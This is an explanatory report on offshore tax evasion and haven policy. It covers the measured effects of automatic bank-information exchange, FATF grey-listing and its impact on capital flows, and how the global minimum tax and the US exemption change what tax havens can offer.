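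This differs sharply from the response to the treaties of 2009. A comparison of two French amnesties also suggests that automatic exchange had more effect than exchange on request. In 2009, when France could only request information about named suspects, an amnesty led people to bring back an estimated €7 billion. During another from 2013 to 2017, as automatic exchange approached, about 45,000 households disclosed €32 billion. Davoine and colleagues also found that the number of taxpayers who declared a foreign account rose from under 150,000 to nearly 400,000. Automatic exchange was not the only reason for these increases, because France had also obtained a leaked list of HSBC's Geneva clients and won several convictions.

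Baselgia (2023), in *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information*, estimates that automatic exchange also led about 107,000 Swiss residents to use the country's tax amnesty. They disclosed 35.2 billion francs, more than 5% of Swiss GDP.

Global estimates are much less certain. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that offshore tax evasion fell by a factor of about three over ten years. In its central scenario, untaxed offshore wealth equalled 3.2% of world GDP in 2022, with a range from 1.8% to 4.4%. These scenarios rely on the Danish results, and Denmark has an unusually well-equipped tax office. However, Boas and colleagues report that research using similar data in France, South Africa and Colombia also found large improvements.

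There is no comparable global estimate for a later year. Oxfam's *Panama Paper stat* (2026) gives $3.55 trillion of untaxed offshore wealth for 2024, but it simply applies the 2022 percentage to 2024 GDP. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, has a far higher figure of $13.6 trillion. Its *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) explains that this comes from a gap in international statistics, where countries report more debts to foreign investors than those investors report owning.

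That gap is a reasonable basis for estimating offshore wealth, but not for estimating how much of it owners still hide. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same gap to estimate that households held about $13 trillion offshore in 2023, declared or not. Offshore wealth has fluctuated around 10% of world GDP since 2001, with no clear trend. Before automatic exchange, owners hid 90% to 95% of it from their tax offices, so counting all of it as hidden was only slightly wrong. Many owners now declare the money they keep abroad, so counting it all as hidden produces a large overestimate.

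### Where evaders went next

The CRS does not cover real estate, so some evaders moved money into property before reporting began. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into UK property, according to research that Parrinello summarises. By January 2026, 26 countries had committed to exchange information on real estate and 76 on crypto-assets.

Others could stay with the same bank and rely on weaknesses in the rules. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) uses leaked records from an Isle of Man bank to see which accounts it reported. The rules let the bank leave 81% of the relevant wealth for others to report, such as investment funds and trust companies. Customers owned some of these entities, so they were responsible for reporting on their own accounts. Of the remaining 19%, foreign tax offices received reports on only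 half. Loopholes exempted another 32% of it, and the bank seems to have broken the rules by not reporting the rest.

This is only one bank, but other evidence also suggests that reporting is incomplete. Boas and colleagues identified Danes who must have had foreign accounts because they transferred money to or from the same foreign account in two consecutive years. After allowing for reports that the tax office could not match to a person, they estimated that foreign banks had failed to report about 30% of these people. The missing accounts were smaller than average and held about 17% of the money. Boas, Collin and colleagues estimate in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* that CRS reports cover 38% to 93% of offshore wealth, depending on the country.

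Part of the problem is that the CRS has no equivalent of FATCA's 30% penalty. Denmark cannot fine a bank in Singapore, and Singapore loses no revenue when the bank misreports a Danish customer. Parrinello cites a 2023 study that found the CRS increased repatriation by up to 73% where havens enforced it strictly, but had no effect where they enforced it weakly.

The CRS also excludes many poor countries. To receive information, a country must be able to send it, and many governments can't afford the necessary systems or meet the data-protection rules. In *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, Godar and Vergara (2026) estimate that 37% of the offshore wealth of people in sub-Saharan Africa falls outside any automatic exchange. The share is 48% for the Middle East and North Africa and close to zero for Europe and Central Asia.

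The United States is the large financial centre most like the fifth haven in the example. Its share of the world's offshore wealth grew from 2% in 2001 to 10% in 2023, while Switzerland's fell from almost half before the financial crisis to 22%. Hong Kong's and Singapore's shares also grew, although both joined the CRS, so much of the movement may reflect Asia's growing wealth. But Faye and colleagues cite evidence that some depositors left havens that had joined the CRS for the United States, which had not.

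Latin Americans have the most reason to use the United States as a haven, because it is close and already holds 44% of their offshore wealth. Automatic exchange nominally covers 76% of what they hold abroad, but American banks do not have to report the people behind a company's account. Godar and Vergara calculate that if money in the United States remains largely secret, the true coverage is only 44%.

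## What does FATF grey-listing do to a country?

A haven faces no penalty for enforcing the bank-reporting rules badly. Governments can penalize countries with weak controls on money laundering (passing off criminal proceeds as honest income), though mostly through private banks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, publishes lists of these countries. It cannot fine them and is not based on a treaty, but foreign banks read the lists and become more cautious about doing business there.

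### How a small club reached almost every country

The G7 founded FATF in 1989 because it feared that drug money was threatening the banking system. The 16 original members were all rich and hosted most of the major financial centres, according to *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, a briefing from GCSP, a security institute in Geneva. By 2019 FATF had 39 members. Its 40 recommendations set out the laws and institutions that a country should have, such as rules requiring banks to establish who their customers are and report suspicious transactions to a national agency.

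Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same recommendations, so more than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to them. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country can face a special review simply for not taking part in a regional body or not letting evaluators publish their results promptly.

Countries evaluate one another through a procedure described in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), by Guillermo Lagarda and Paulina Verastegui of the Inter-American Development Bank. A team of about five experts from other countries, including a lawyer, a financial specialist and a police or customs specialist, studies the evaluated country's laws and then visits for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, the full membership debates the team's report and makes the final decision on it.

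The report grades the country on each recommendation and on 11 outcomes, which measure whether the laws work in practice. A country enters review if it does badly on 20 or more recommendations, on most of the outcomes, or on three or more of six core recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime. A FATF member or regional body can also nominate a country because of a specific risk, whatever its grades.

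A country that enters review because of its grades normally has a year to improve before FATF considers listing it. If it makes too little progress, FATF draws up an action plan with the government, which must commit to it at a high political level. Experts from the region then meet the government three times a year, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025). To leave the list, the country must complete all or nearly all of the plan, and inspectors must visit to confirm that the reforms are under way and likely to last.

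### The old list and the new ones

FATF's first list was more confrontational. In June 2000, the same month the OECD published its tax blacklist, FATF named 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Panama, Nauru, Israel and Russia. It later added eight more. None of the 23 was a FATF member when it was named, and none had agreed to an action plan beforehand. FATF removed the last of them, Myanmar, in October 2006.

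The present system dates from 2007 and has two lists. Countries on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", have promised to carry out an action plan. Countries on the blacklist have more serious failings, and FATF asks all governments to take precautions against them.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, shows 22 jurisdictions on the grey list. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

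| List | Members after October 2026 | What FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | To take the listing into account when they assess risk |
| Blacklist | Myanmar | To check transactions more closely |
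| Blacklist | Iran, North Korea | To apply countermeasures, such as refusing to let their banks open branches |

Most countries eventually get off FATF's lists. By October 2024, FATF had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions and removed 85 of them after reforms, according to *Black and grey lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit.

### Why a bank drops a customer

FATF does not ask banks to make extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries. FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor, notes in *International cooperation* (2026) that FATF opposes cutting off whole classes of customers. National regulators still tell firms to pay attention to the list. For example, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages them to include it in their risk assessments.

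A bank that follows this advice may find that some customers no longer pay. Suppose a New York bank handles dollar payments for a small foreign bank and earns R in yearly fees. Checking those payments costs c. With probability q the New York bank misses a laundering case and pays a penalty P. It makes money on the account only if

R > c + qP.

Suppose a New York bank earns $300,000 a year in fees from a small bank's account and spends $100,000 on checks. If it also faces a 0.2% chance of a $50 million penalty, the expected penalty is $100,000, which leaves a profit of $100,000. FATF then grey-lists the small bank's country. The New York bank raises its spending on checks to $180,000 and its estimate of the chance of a penalty to 0.3%. Its expected costs are now $330,000, more than the fees, so it closes the account, even though the small bank may have done nothing wrong. It would have kept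 a client that brought in $3 million a year despite the same increase in costs, so grey-listing should do the most damage to countries whose banks bring in little business.

Many banks make part of this adjustment automatically. Their software sorts countries into risk categories, and Lagarda and Verastegui explain that banks typically update these only when FATF publishes its decision. The publication date therefore matters even if banks have known for months that a country was in trouble.

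Banks and investors may restrict a listed country's access to capital, which gives its government a reason to reform. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that it works only if investors trust the body that makes the assessment and the countries it assesses are competing for investors' money. Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. She also compared 39 countries, ten of them listed, between 2010 and 2015, and estimated that listing reduced bank inflows by about 15% to 16%.

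### How much money stays away

The best-known estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It covers all types of foreign capital entering emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, and found that inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP around the time of a listing. Foreign direct investment accounted for 3.0 percentage points of this, and purchases of shares and bonds for 2.9. Bank loans, trade credit and other flows fell by 3.6 points in a separate estimate, so the three figures do not sum to the total.

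The 7.6% figure is the drop in a quarter's inflows as a share of that quarter's GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year produces about $25 billion a quarter, so it would receive roughly $1.9 billion less in a quarter. Applying the 7.6% to annual GDP would give $7.6 billion, four times as much.

It is hard to separate the effect of listing from everything else that moves capital, such as American interest rates or a country's credit rating. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, many of them variants of one another. They used lasso, a machine-learning method that fits a regression but penalises large coefficients, so that variables which explain little drop out. They ran it once to find which variables predict capital inflows and again to find which predict listing. They then ran an ordinary regression on the listing itself and every variable that either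 run had selected.

The 95% confidence interval for the drop in inflows runs from 4.6% to 10.5% of GDP, but this range understates the uncertainty. Only 28 of the 81 countries in the regression had ever been on the grey list, and listing episodes made up about 0.7% of the observations. The main estimate covers the three quarters before and after the announcement, but the effect falls to 4.8% with one quarter on either side and rises to 8.2% with four. A wide window includes investors who left because they expected the listing, but also any who left because of the corruption or political trouble that led to it. Inflows recovered fairly soon after the initial drop, so the estimate should be read as a temporary shock rather than a permanent loss.

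Lagarda and Verastegui used related methods on 86 countries, with data up to 2024, and found a much smaller effect. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same $100 billion economy. They also compared inflows immediately before and after publication, which should exclude most slow-moving causes, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 points. Countries that left the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because banks that have closed an account are slow to reopen it. Some of the missing money may have moved into informal transfers or cryptocurrency, which their data do not cover.

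Several earlier studies found little or nothing. Kida and Paetzold summarise them:

- Kudrle found little systematic effect of grey-listing on bank flows in 38 tax havens.
- Farias and de Almeida estimated that listing reduced foreign direct investment in Latin America and the Caribbean by only 0.3 to 0.4 points of GDP.
- Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no consistent effect on total bank flows in 126 countries.
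- Collin, Cook and Soramaki used records of international payments and found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, but sent about as many as before.

Some of these studies used annual data, which can easily miss a drop that lasts a few quarters. The samples also differ, which matters because a large offshore centre may keep customers that a poor country would lose. For a typical listed country, a temporary fall in inflows of one or two per cent of GDP is a more reasonable expectation than 7.6%, and some countries will have no measurable loss.

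Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, go further and question whether market pressure explains FATF's influence at all. Their objection seriously challenges Morse's theory, but it casts less doubt on whether the list works, because a finance minister who believes that investors will leave has a reason to pass a law even if they would have stayed. Officials may also want to avoid embarrassment, or use the list to win support at home for reforms they already favoured.

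### Nauru and the United Arab Emirates

Nauru, a Pacific island that had licensed 400 offshore banks, was on FATF's first list in June 2000. Some large banks, including the Bank of New York, had already stopped handling dollar transfers involving the island. Nauru passed a law against money laundering in August 2001, but its offshore banks stayed open. That December FATF asked its members to apply countermeasures, and a year later the US Treasury named Nauru a primary money-laundering concern, which allowed the Treasury to cut the island off from American banks.

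The government cancelled the licences in 2003. FATF lifted the countermeasures in October 2004 and took Nauru off the list a year later. The pressure ended a business, which few other campaigns against havens have done. Dainoff observes that almost every tax haven complies with international demands in some form, but very few have stopped being havens. However, ending Nauru's business took more than a listing, and the country had almost nothing to bargain with.

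FATF put the United Arab Emirates on its grey list in March 2022, partly because the country prosecuted too few money laundering cases and poorly supervised businesses such as gold dealers and estate agents. The government increased fines and inspections and gave its financial intelligence unit more staff. By the time FATF removed the country from the list in February 2024, it was also prosecuting more laundering cases and sending more requests for evidence to other countries.

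Foreign direct investment in the Emirates rose despite the listing, from about $21 billion in 2021 to about $31 billion in 2023, according to United Nations figures. High oil prices and an influx of Russian money after the invasion of Ukraine were pushing it up, so it might have risen faster without the listing. But no foreign bank was likely to give up Dubai's business to save on compliance costs, and the government may have been more concerned with protecting the country's reputation as a financial centre than with replacing lost capital.

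The EU's own list of high-risk countries usually follows FATF's, but in April 2024 the European Parliament objected to removing the Emirates because it thought they had not changed enough. They stayed on the EU list until 2025.

### Rules on paper

FATF can check far more easily whether a country has passed a law than whether the law stops criminals. It added the 11 outcomes to its evaluations partly for this reason, but the ratings still depend on what evaluators learn from officials during a two-week visit. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman tested one rule directly in *Global Shell Games* (2014).

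The rule is that authorities should be able to find out who really owns a company. In practice, this often means that the firms that set up companies must ask their customers for identity documents. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to form a company discreetly, and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of these firms in over 180 countries. They randomly varied the messages, so that some appeared to come from a customer in a low-risk country such as Denmark or New Zealand, and others from someone who seemed likely to be a corrupt official or to be financing terrorism.

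Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms were no more careful when reminded of the international rules, and they were less careful when offered extra money for secrecy. Firms in tax havens and in poor countries followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

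An email exchange shows only what a firm asks for at the start. Some firms that asked for nothing might have demanded a passport later, and some that asked for one might have accepted a forgery. But this problem would have to affect rich countries much more than havens to explain the difference between them.

These results count against FATF's claim to have set a worldwide standard, because so many firms ignored it. They also suggest that pressure can change firms' behavior as well as laws. Havens such as Cayman had been under threat of blacklisting for a decade, and their firms had learned to ask for passports, while Delaware had faced no comparable pressure. If listing had changed only the laws, firms in the havens should have complied no better than firms in the countries that wrote the rules.

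Banks can check customers' passports without preventing much crime. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the report of a meeting of banks, officials and campaigners in Vilnius, puts the yearly cost of compliance in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Authorities confiscate little, and nobody has measured how much crime the rules prevent. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise stress that a fall in capital inflows is evidence of pressure on a country, not of a drop in money laundering.

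### Who gets listed

Critics have long accused FATF of being harder on outsiders than on its own members. This was true of the first list, which covered only non-members. FATF has since grey-listed several members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, so critics now have to make a narrower claim.

The criteria for grey-listing count failures across a country's whole system. A small country with mediocre laws throughout can therefore be listed while a large one with a single serious gap is not, even if far more dirty money flows through that gap. The United States is the best example. In its 2016 evaluation it received the lowest possible grade for the transparency of company ownership, which is what the shell-company experiment tested, but it stayed off the list because it did well in most other areas.

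Members can also use the process against their rivals. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. Pakistan had real deficiencies, and it left the list in October 2022 after completing its action plans, so he may have been partly boasting. By contrast, FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but has never put it on either of the current lists, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

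Listing also hurts the countries least able to cope with it. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that banking inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies, compared with 0.9% in advanced ones. They cite research linking grey-listing to lower development aid, and an argument by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues that poor countries can get caught in cycles of superficial reform. A government with few trained investigators may assign them to work that satisfies evaluators instead of to the crimes that matter most locally.

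FATF responded in October 2024 by changing which countries it reviews first. Among countries with poor evaluations, it now prioritizes its own members, high-income countries and any country with more than $10 billion in financial assets (previously $5 billion). It will review the least developed countries only if it agrees that they pose a significant risk, and it can give them two years to improve before considering a listing. FATF (2024) expected the change to halve the number of countries with little administrative capacity that it lists in the new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will last almost six years.

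In October 2024 the FATF proposed making its rules more proportionate to risk, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF outcomes of plenary on 23–25 October 2024* (2024). It adopted the change in February 2025 so that banks would have less reason to turn away poor customers with simple accounts.

Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, wanted FATF to go further. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), he called for higher standards for the international financial centres through which illicit money still flows. The new priorities make FATF more likely to review such a centre if it fails its evaluation, but a centre with one large gap may still pass.

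## How does the global minimum tax change what havens can offer?

Blacklists and bank reports do little to stop a multinational from booking its profits in a haven openly and lawfully. The OECD's first campaign against havens targeted this practice too, but the OECD dropped that part after business associations opposed it. Governments took up the issue again in October 2021, when more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a global minimum tax, also called Pillar Two. The tax covers multinational groups with yearly revenue above €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15% in every country where they operate. The first countries applied it in 2024.

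If a haven taxes below the minimum, the global minimum tax agreement lets other governments collect the difference. This gives the haven a reason to collect it first, although the agreement does not require it to raise its tax rate.

### Who collects the difference

A group works out its effective tax rate in each country by dividing the tax it pays there by the profit it makes there. If the rate is below 15%, a top-up tax is due. The rules exclude some profit to allow for real activity, in proportion to the group's local payroll and its local tangible assets, such as buildings and machines. If P is the profit, S the excluded part and e the effective rate, the top-up tax is

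(15% − e) × (P − S).

Suppose a group makes a profit of €100 million in a haven with no corporate tax, and the rules exclude €20 million of that profit for its staff and buildings there. The top-up tax is 15% of the remaining €80 million, or €12 million.

The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the order in which governments may claim this money. The haven comes first, if it has its own top-up tax on large groups (a "qualified domestic minimum top-up tax"). If it has none, the home state can charge the parent company under the "income inclusion rule". If the home state makes no claim either, other countries where the group operates can collect the money under the "undertaxed profits rule" and divide it according to how much of the group's business each hosts.

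| Haven has its own top-up tax | Home state claims | Other states claim | Who receives the €12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no | The haven |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | The home state |
| No | No | Yes | The other states, in shares |
| No | No | No | Nobody |

In the first three cases the group pays €12 million. A haven that keeps a zero rate therefore saves the group nothing and lets another government collect the money. A commentator in Guernsey Press' *Former Treasury minister frustrated as islands align on 15% tax* (2023) said that companies that have to pay 15% somewhere "may as well pay it here."

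Havens kept their rates low partly because a haven that raised them alone would lose business to its neighbours. The minimum tax reduces this risk, because a neighbour's zero rate no longer saves a large group much. A haven can also keep its old rates for businesses the minimum tax doesn't cover. The Government of Jersey says the vast majority of the island's businesses are below the threshold and will stay under its existing regime, which taxes most companies at zero.

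### Why it works without everyone

When governments attacked bank secrecy one treaty at a time, depositors moved their money to havens that had not signed. A multinational gains much less from finding a haven that has not adopted the global minimum tax. If its home state collects the minimum tax that the haven does not, the haven's refusal changes only which government receives the money.

A home state may also refuse, perhaps to protect its own companies. If the group in the example has factories in France and Germany, and both make the third claim, they can collect the €12 million between them. The home state then gives up revenue without helping the group. The scheme fails only if the group can avoid all three claims, which is easiest for a company with little business abroad.

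Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026) found in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* that 155 of 218 tax systems, including those of the United States, China and India, had adopted none of the three claims by 2026. Local top-up taxes had been adopted by 62 systems, the home state's claim by 47, and the third claim by 33, often in addition to the others. Of the 22 jurisdictions they class as tax havens, 14 had a local top-up tax.

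Countries also seem to respond to what their investors' home states do. In a sample of 104 countries, Koch and colleagues found that a country was about 7.7 percentage points more likely to have a local top-up tax when the share of its ten main investor countries making the second claim was 10 percentage points higher. The incentive would produce this pattern, but the correlation probably overstates how much havens react to home states, because European countries invest heavily in one another and an EU directive pushed most of them to adopt the rules together.

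The minimum tax narrows the difference in tax between countries without closing it. Before the minimum tax, a group could save €25 million by shifting €100 million of profit from a country with a 25% rate to a zero-tax haven where it had no staff or buildings. It now pays €15 million in top-up tax and saves €10 million.

Every extra €10 million of profit excluded for real activity in the haven cuts the bill by €1.5 million. But the exclusion falls to 5% of local payroll and assets by 2033, when the €20 million exclusion in the first example would require €400 million of payroll and assets. A postbox company with neither would get no exclusion, while a large factory or data centre could get a valuable one.

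### What the first year showed

The OECD published its first measurements in July 2026. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (Contreras, Hugger and Zawisza, 2026) compares how multinationals just above and just below the €750 million threshold changed after the tax began. Companies below the threshold did not owe the tax, so their changes indicate what would have happened to the larger ones without it.

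*Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (Michel, 2026) reports that the effective tax rate of groups covered by the tax rose by 1.7 percentage points relative to groups not covered. Andersen's *2026 OECD Corporate Tax Update* (2026) reports that the increase was clearest among groups with the most low-taxed profit, which makes it more likely that the tax caused it. Contreras and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment.

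Contreras and colleagues also estimated that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue. They calculated this from the estimated rise in tax rates, not from government receipts, so its accuracy depends on whether groups near the threshold are a good guide to much larger ones.

The often-quoted fall in profit shifting comes from a separate economic model. OECD (2026) compares a simulated world with the minimum tax to one without it. Nobody has yet measured such a fall.

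| Effect of the minimum tax | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Effective tax rate of covered groups, 2024 | Measured | Up 1.7 points |
| Investment and employment, 2024 | Measured | No significant fall |
| Corporate tax revenue, 2024 | Calculated from measured tax rates | Up 2.4% to 3.4% |
| Corporate tax revenue, per year | Modelled | Up 3.2% to 5.4% |
| Profit shifting | Modelled | Down 22.6% to 44.6% |

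All these figures are lower than the forecast in the OECD's paper *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024), which was $155 billion to $192 billion a year, or 6.5% to 8.1% of corporate tax revenue. Thomas, reporting for Reuters, attributes the gap to the new estimate covering only the first year. That explains part of it, since no country made the third claim in 2024 and many local top-up taxes began later. But the OECD's new model also predicts less revenue than the old one even after the tax has taken full effect. The new model accounts for the countries that never joined and for an exemption that American companies have since obtained.

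Michel, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes the shortfall as a sign that the OECD never had a good idea of how much the tax would raise. In 2020 the OECD forecast that a broader plan would bring in about 4% of corporate tax revenue. In 2023 it forecast 9% from the minimum tax alone, and the first-year estimate is about a third of that. He argues that the early models used old data that overstated profit shifting and assumed that nearly every country would join. His argument is a good reason to distrust both the revenue forecasts and the modelled fall in profit shifting.

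Using other estimates of how companies respond to taxes, he also expects a rise of 1.7 points to eventually reduce investment by about 8%. One year is too short to rule this out, because companies plan large projects years ahead. But such estimates often come from a country that changed its tax on its own, where some of the lost investment moved abroad. A tax that still applies when a company moves abroad gives it less reason to move, so the 8% may be too high.

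Michel's broadest objection is that countries did not need a global agreement. Tax rates rose most for groups whose home states made the second claim, and any country could have taxed its own multinationals in this way. The United States had done so since 2017. Most governments had not, partly because a country that acts alone puts its own companies at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. The agreement reduced that disadvantage by letting countries tax the rivals as well.

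### Windfalls for the islands

Bermuda had no corporate income tax until 2025. It now charges 15%, but only to groups above the €750 million threshold. By September 2026 it had collected more than $1 billion (Solomon, 2026, *Burt*), or over $15,000 for each of its roughly 64,000 residents. *Payroll taxes to be cut as bigger budget surplus is forecast* (The Royal Gazette, 2026) reported in November that the government would use its stronger finances to cut payroll taxes for employers and employees.

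This income may not last. Fox (2026), in *Expect leaner CIT revenues ahead, Abic chairman warns*, attributes it to unusually strong profits in international business and quotes the head of an industry association, who expects lower revenue in future. Some companies have also left. Kent (2026), in *Exempt company numbers drop as tax kicks in*, reports that the number of "exempted" companies, which foreigners use for business outside Bermuda, fell below 10,000 in late 2025 for the first time in at least six years. The new tax may explain only part of this drop, because it does not apply to companies in smaller groups.

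Guernsey introduced its top-up tax in January 2025. Officials had predicted it would raise between £10 million and £40 million a year, and GPEG, a local policy group, warned that the island might lose money because many large companies would no longer have a tax reason to be there. In September 2026 the government raised its estimate to £88 million for 2025, £84 million for 2026 and £79 million for 2027, according to Guernsey Press' *Company tax receipts expected to far exceed early estimates* (2026).

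Guernsey Press' *Parkinson is vindicated by revised Pillar Two estimates* (2026) reports that these figures are still forecasts, based partly on the first payments neighbouring Jersey had received, and that Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, asked colleagues not to treat the money as "cash in our pocket". The estimate would have been £93 million a year if no companies left, so the lower figures allow for departures to reduce revenue by about £28 million over three years, or 10%.

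*Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck 2026) reports that Parkinson told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals were relocating from Guernsey because of the tax. He had argued for years that officials were too pessimistic, so he has some interest in a low number, but the payments in Jersey support his figure. Companies may also be waiting to see how the rules work before they move, and Parkinson expects receipts to fall after two or three years as companies adapt.

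Barbados is a reason not to generalise from these islands. It expects to lose $115 million in corporate tax as about 27 companies leave, according to Nation News' *Major reduction in corporate tax revenue expected* (2026), although the minimum tax is only one possible reason they are leaving.

Almost anything a zero-tax island collects is new money, while countries that already taxed companies have more to lose. An earlier OECD estimate, reported by The Royal Gazette, was that investment hubs (places where the stock of foreign direct investment exceeds 150% of GDP, such as Bermuda, Ireland and Singapore) would lose about 30% of their tax base as profit shifting declined. If a country that taxed €100 million of profit at 12.5% lost that share and taxed the remaining €70 million at 15%, its revenue would fall from €12.5 million to €10.5 million, even before any exclusion for real activity.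 A zero-tax island that lost the same share would go from collecting nothing to collecting €10.5 million. Ireland, which has a 12.5% rate, is nevertheless gaining revenue so far, which suggests that its tax base has not shrunk by anything close to 30%.

The tax commentator Andrew Leahey argues that the minimum tax should be judged by whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits, rather than by havens' revenues. First-year measurements suggest that multinationals are paying more. But a haven that collects 15% and returns part of it in another form could restore much of the incentive to shift profits.

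### From low rates to tax credits

A tax credit can lower a company's tax bill by much more than it lowers the effective rate that the minimum tax measures. The rules treat certain credits as income if the government pays them in cash when the company owes too little tax to use them, while other credits count as a cut in tax.

Suppose a group earns €100 million in a haven, pays €15 million in tax, and receives a €5 million credit from the haven. If the credit counts as a tax cut, the group has paid only €10 million, or 10%. Leaving aside the exclusion for real activity, it owes a top-up tax of €5 million, which cancels the credit.

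If the €5 million credit counts as income, the group has paid €15 million on €105 million, or 14.3%, and owes another €0.75 million to reach the 15% minimum. After the credit, its net payment is €10.75 million on the original €100 million of profit, so the haven has offered a real rate of 10.75%.

Koch and colleagues list Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore among the countries that have introduced or redesigned tax credits to fit the rules. Bermuda passed a package of credits in 2025, including one aimed mainly at multinational insurers that depends on their employment and spending on the island. The EU Tax Observatory had warned that havens could use generous credits to keep offering multinationals very low effective tax rates.

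Another change in January 2026 made some incentives even more attractive by letting a group count certain tax breaks for spending or production as if it had paid the tax. According to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026), the benefit is capped based on payroll and tangible assets. Under the main version of the cap, it cannot exceed 5.5% of the group's local payroll or of the yearly depreciation on its local assets, whichever is larger.

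Unlike a zero rate, these incentives usually reward spending on staff, research or equipment, and a small island has limited room for any of these. They also cost the government money, while a zero rate on profits that would otherwise have stayed abroad costs it almost nothing. Rich governments can afford the incentives more easily than poor ones. Many developing countries have attracted factories with tax holidays, which are simple to run but vulnerable to the top-up tax. Vietnam, for example, has been looking for alternatives.

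Low tax rates persist under the global minimum tax. Among low-tax jurisdictions with a GDP under $10 billion, the average official rate rose from 3.35% in 2021 to 5.97% in 2025. Among larger ones, it rose only from 8.5% to 9.06%. Ireland and Hungary kept their old rates and added a top-up tax for large groups, so the lower rate still applies to smaller companies and to large groups' profits that are excluded from the top-up.

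### The American exemption

The second and third claims allow foreign governments to tax the profits that American multinationals make in havens. President Trump objected to this as an extraterritorial tax on American income and withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax, known as section 899 or the "revenge tax", on companies and investors from countries that had adopted the rules. Congress dropped the proposal that June, and the G7 announced that groups with an American parent would be exempt from the second and third claims.

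On 5 January 2026, 147 countries and territories agreed on the details of this "side-by-side" arrangement. Exempt groups can treat the top-up tax under both claims as zero everywhere, starting with the 2026 financial year. The justification is that the United States already has its own minimum taxes on domestic and foreign profits. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but as of January only the United States had qualified.

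Local top-up taxes still apply to American groups. If an American multinational makes €100 million in Guernsey and has the same €20 million exclusion as before, it still owes Guernsey €12 million. According to Mayer Brown, if a haven exempted American groups, its local tax would lose its official status. The haven could not then rely on having the first claim on the profits of European groups. The United States must also credit companies for local top-up taxes when it taxes their foreign profits.

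If the same American group makes its profit in the Cayman Islands, which has no top-up tax, only the American tax remains. That tax is weaker than the global minimum because it mostly combines a company's foreign profits instead of treating each country separately. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a zero-tax haven and another $100 million in a country with a 30% rate. Its average foreign rate is 15%, so a 15% minimum on the average would collect nothing. The global minimum tax uses a separate rate for each country, and the haven's rate would be zero.

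A haven's incentive to tax therefore depends on which American companies it hosts. If a company would otherwise owe US tax on its haven profits, a local top-up tax mostly transfers money from the US Treasury to the haven, because of the credit. But a company that has already met the American minimum with taxes paid elsewhere would bear the local tax itself. Such a company has a reason to prefer Cayman, which has no top-up tax, to Guernsey, which does. Cayman can again attract these companies from havens that have the tax, so it has a reason not to introduce one.

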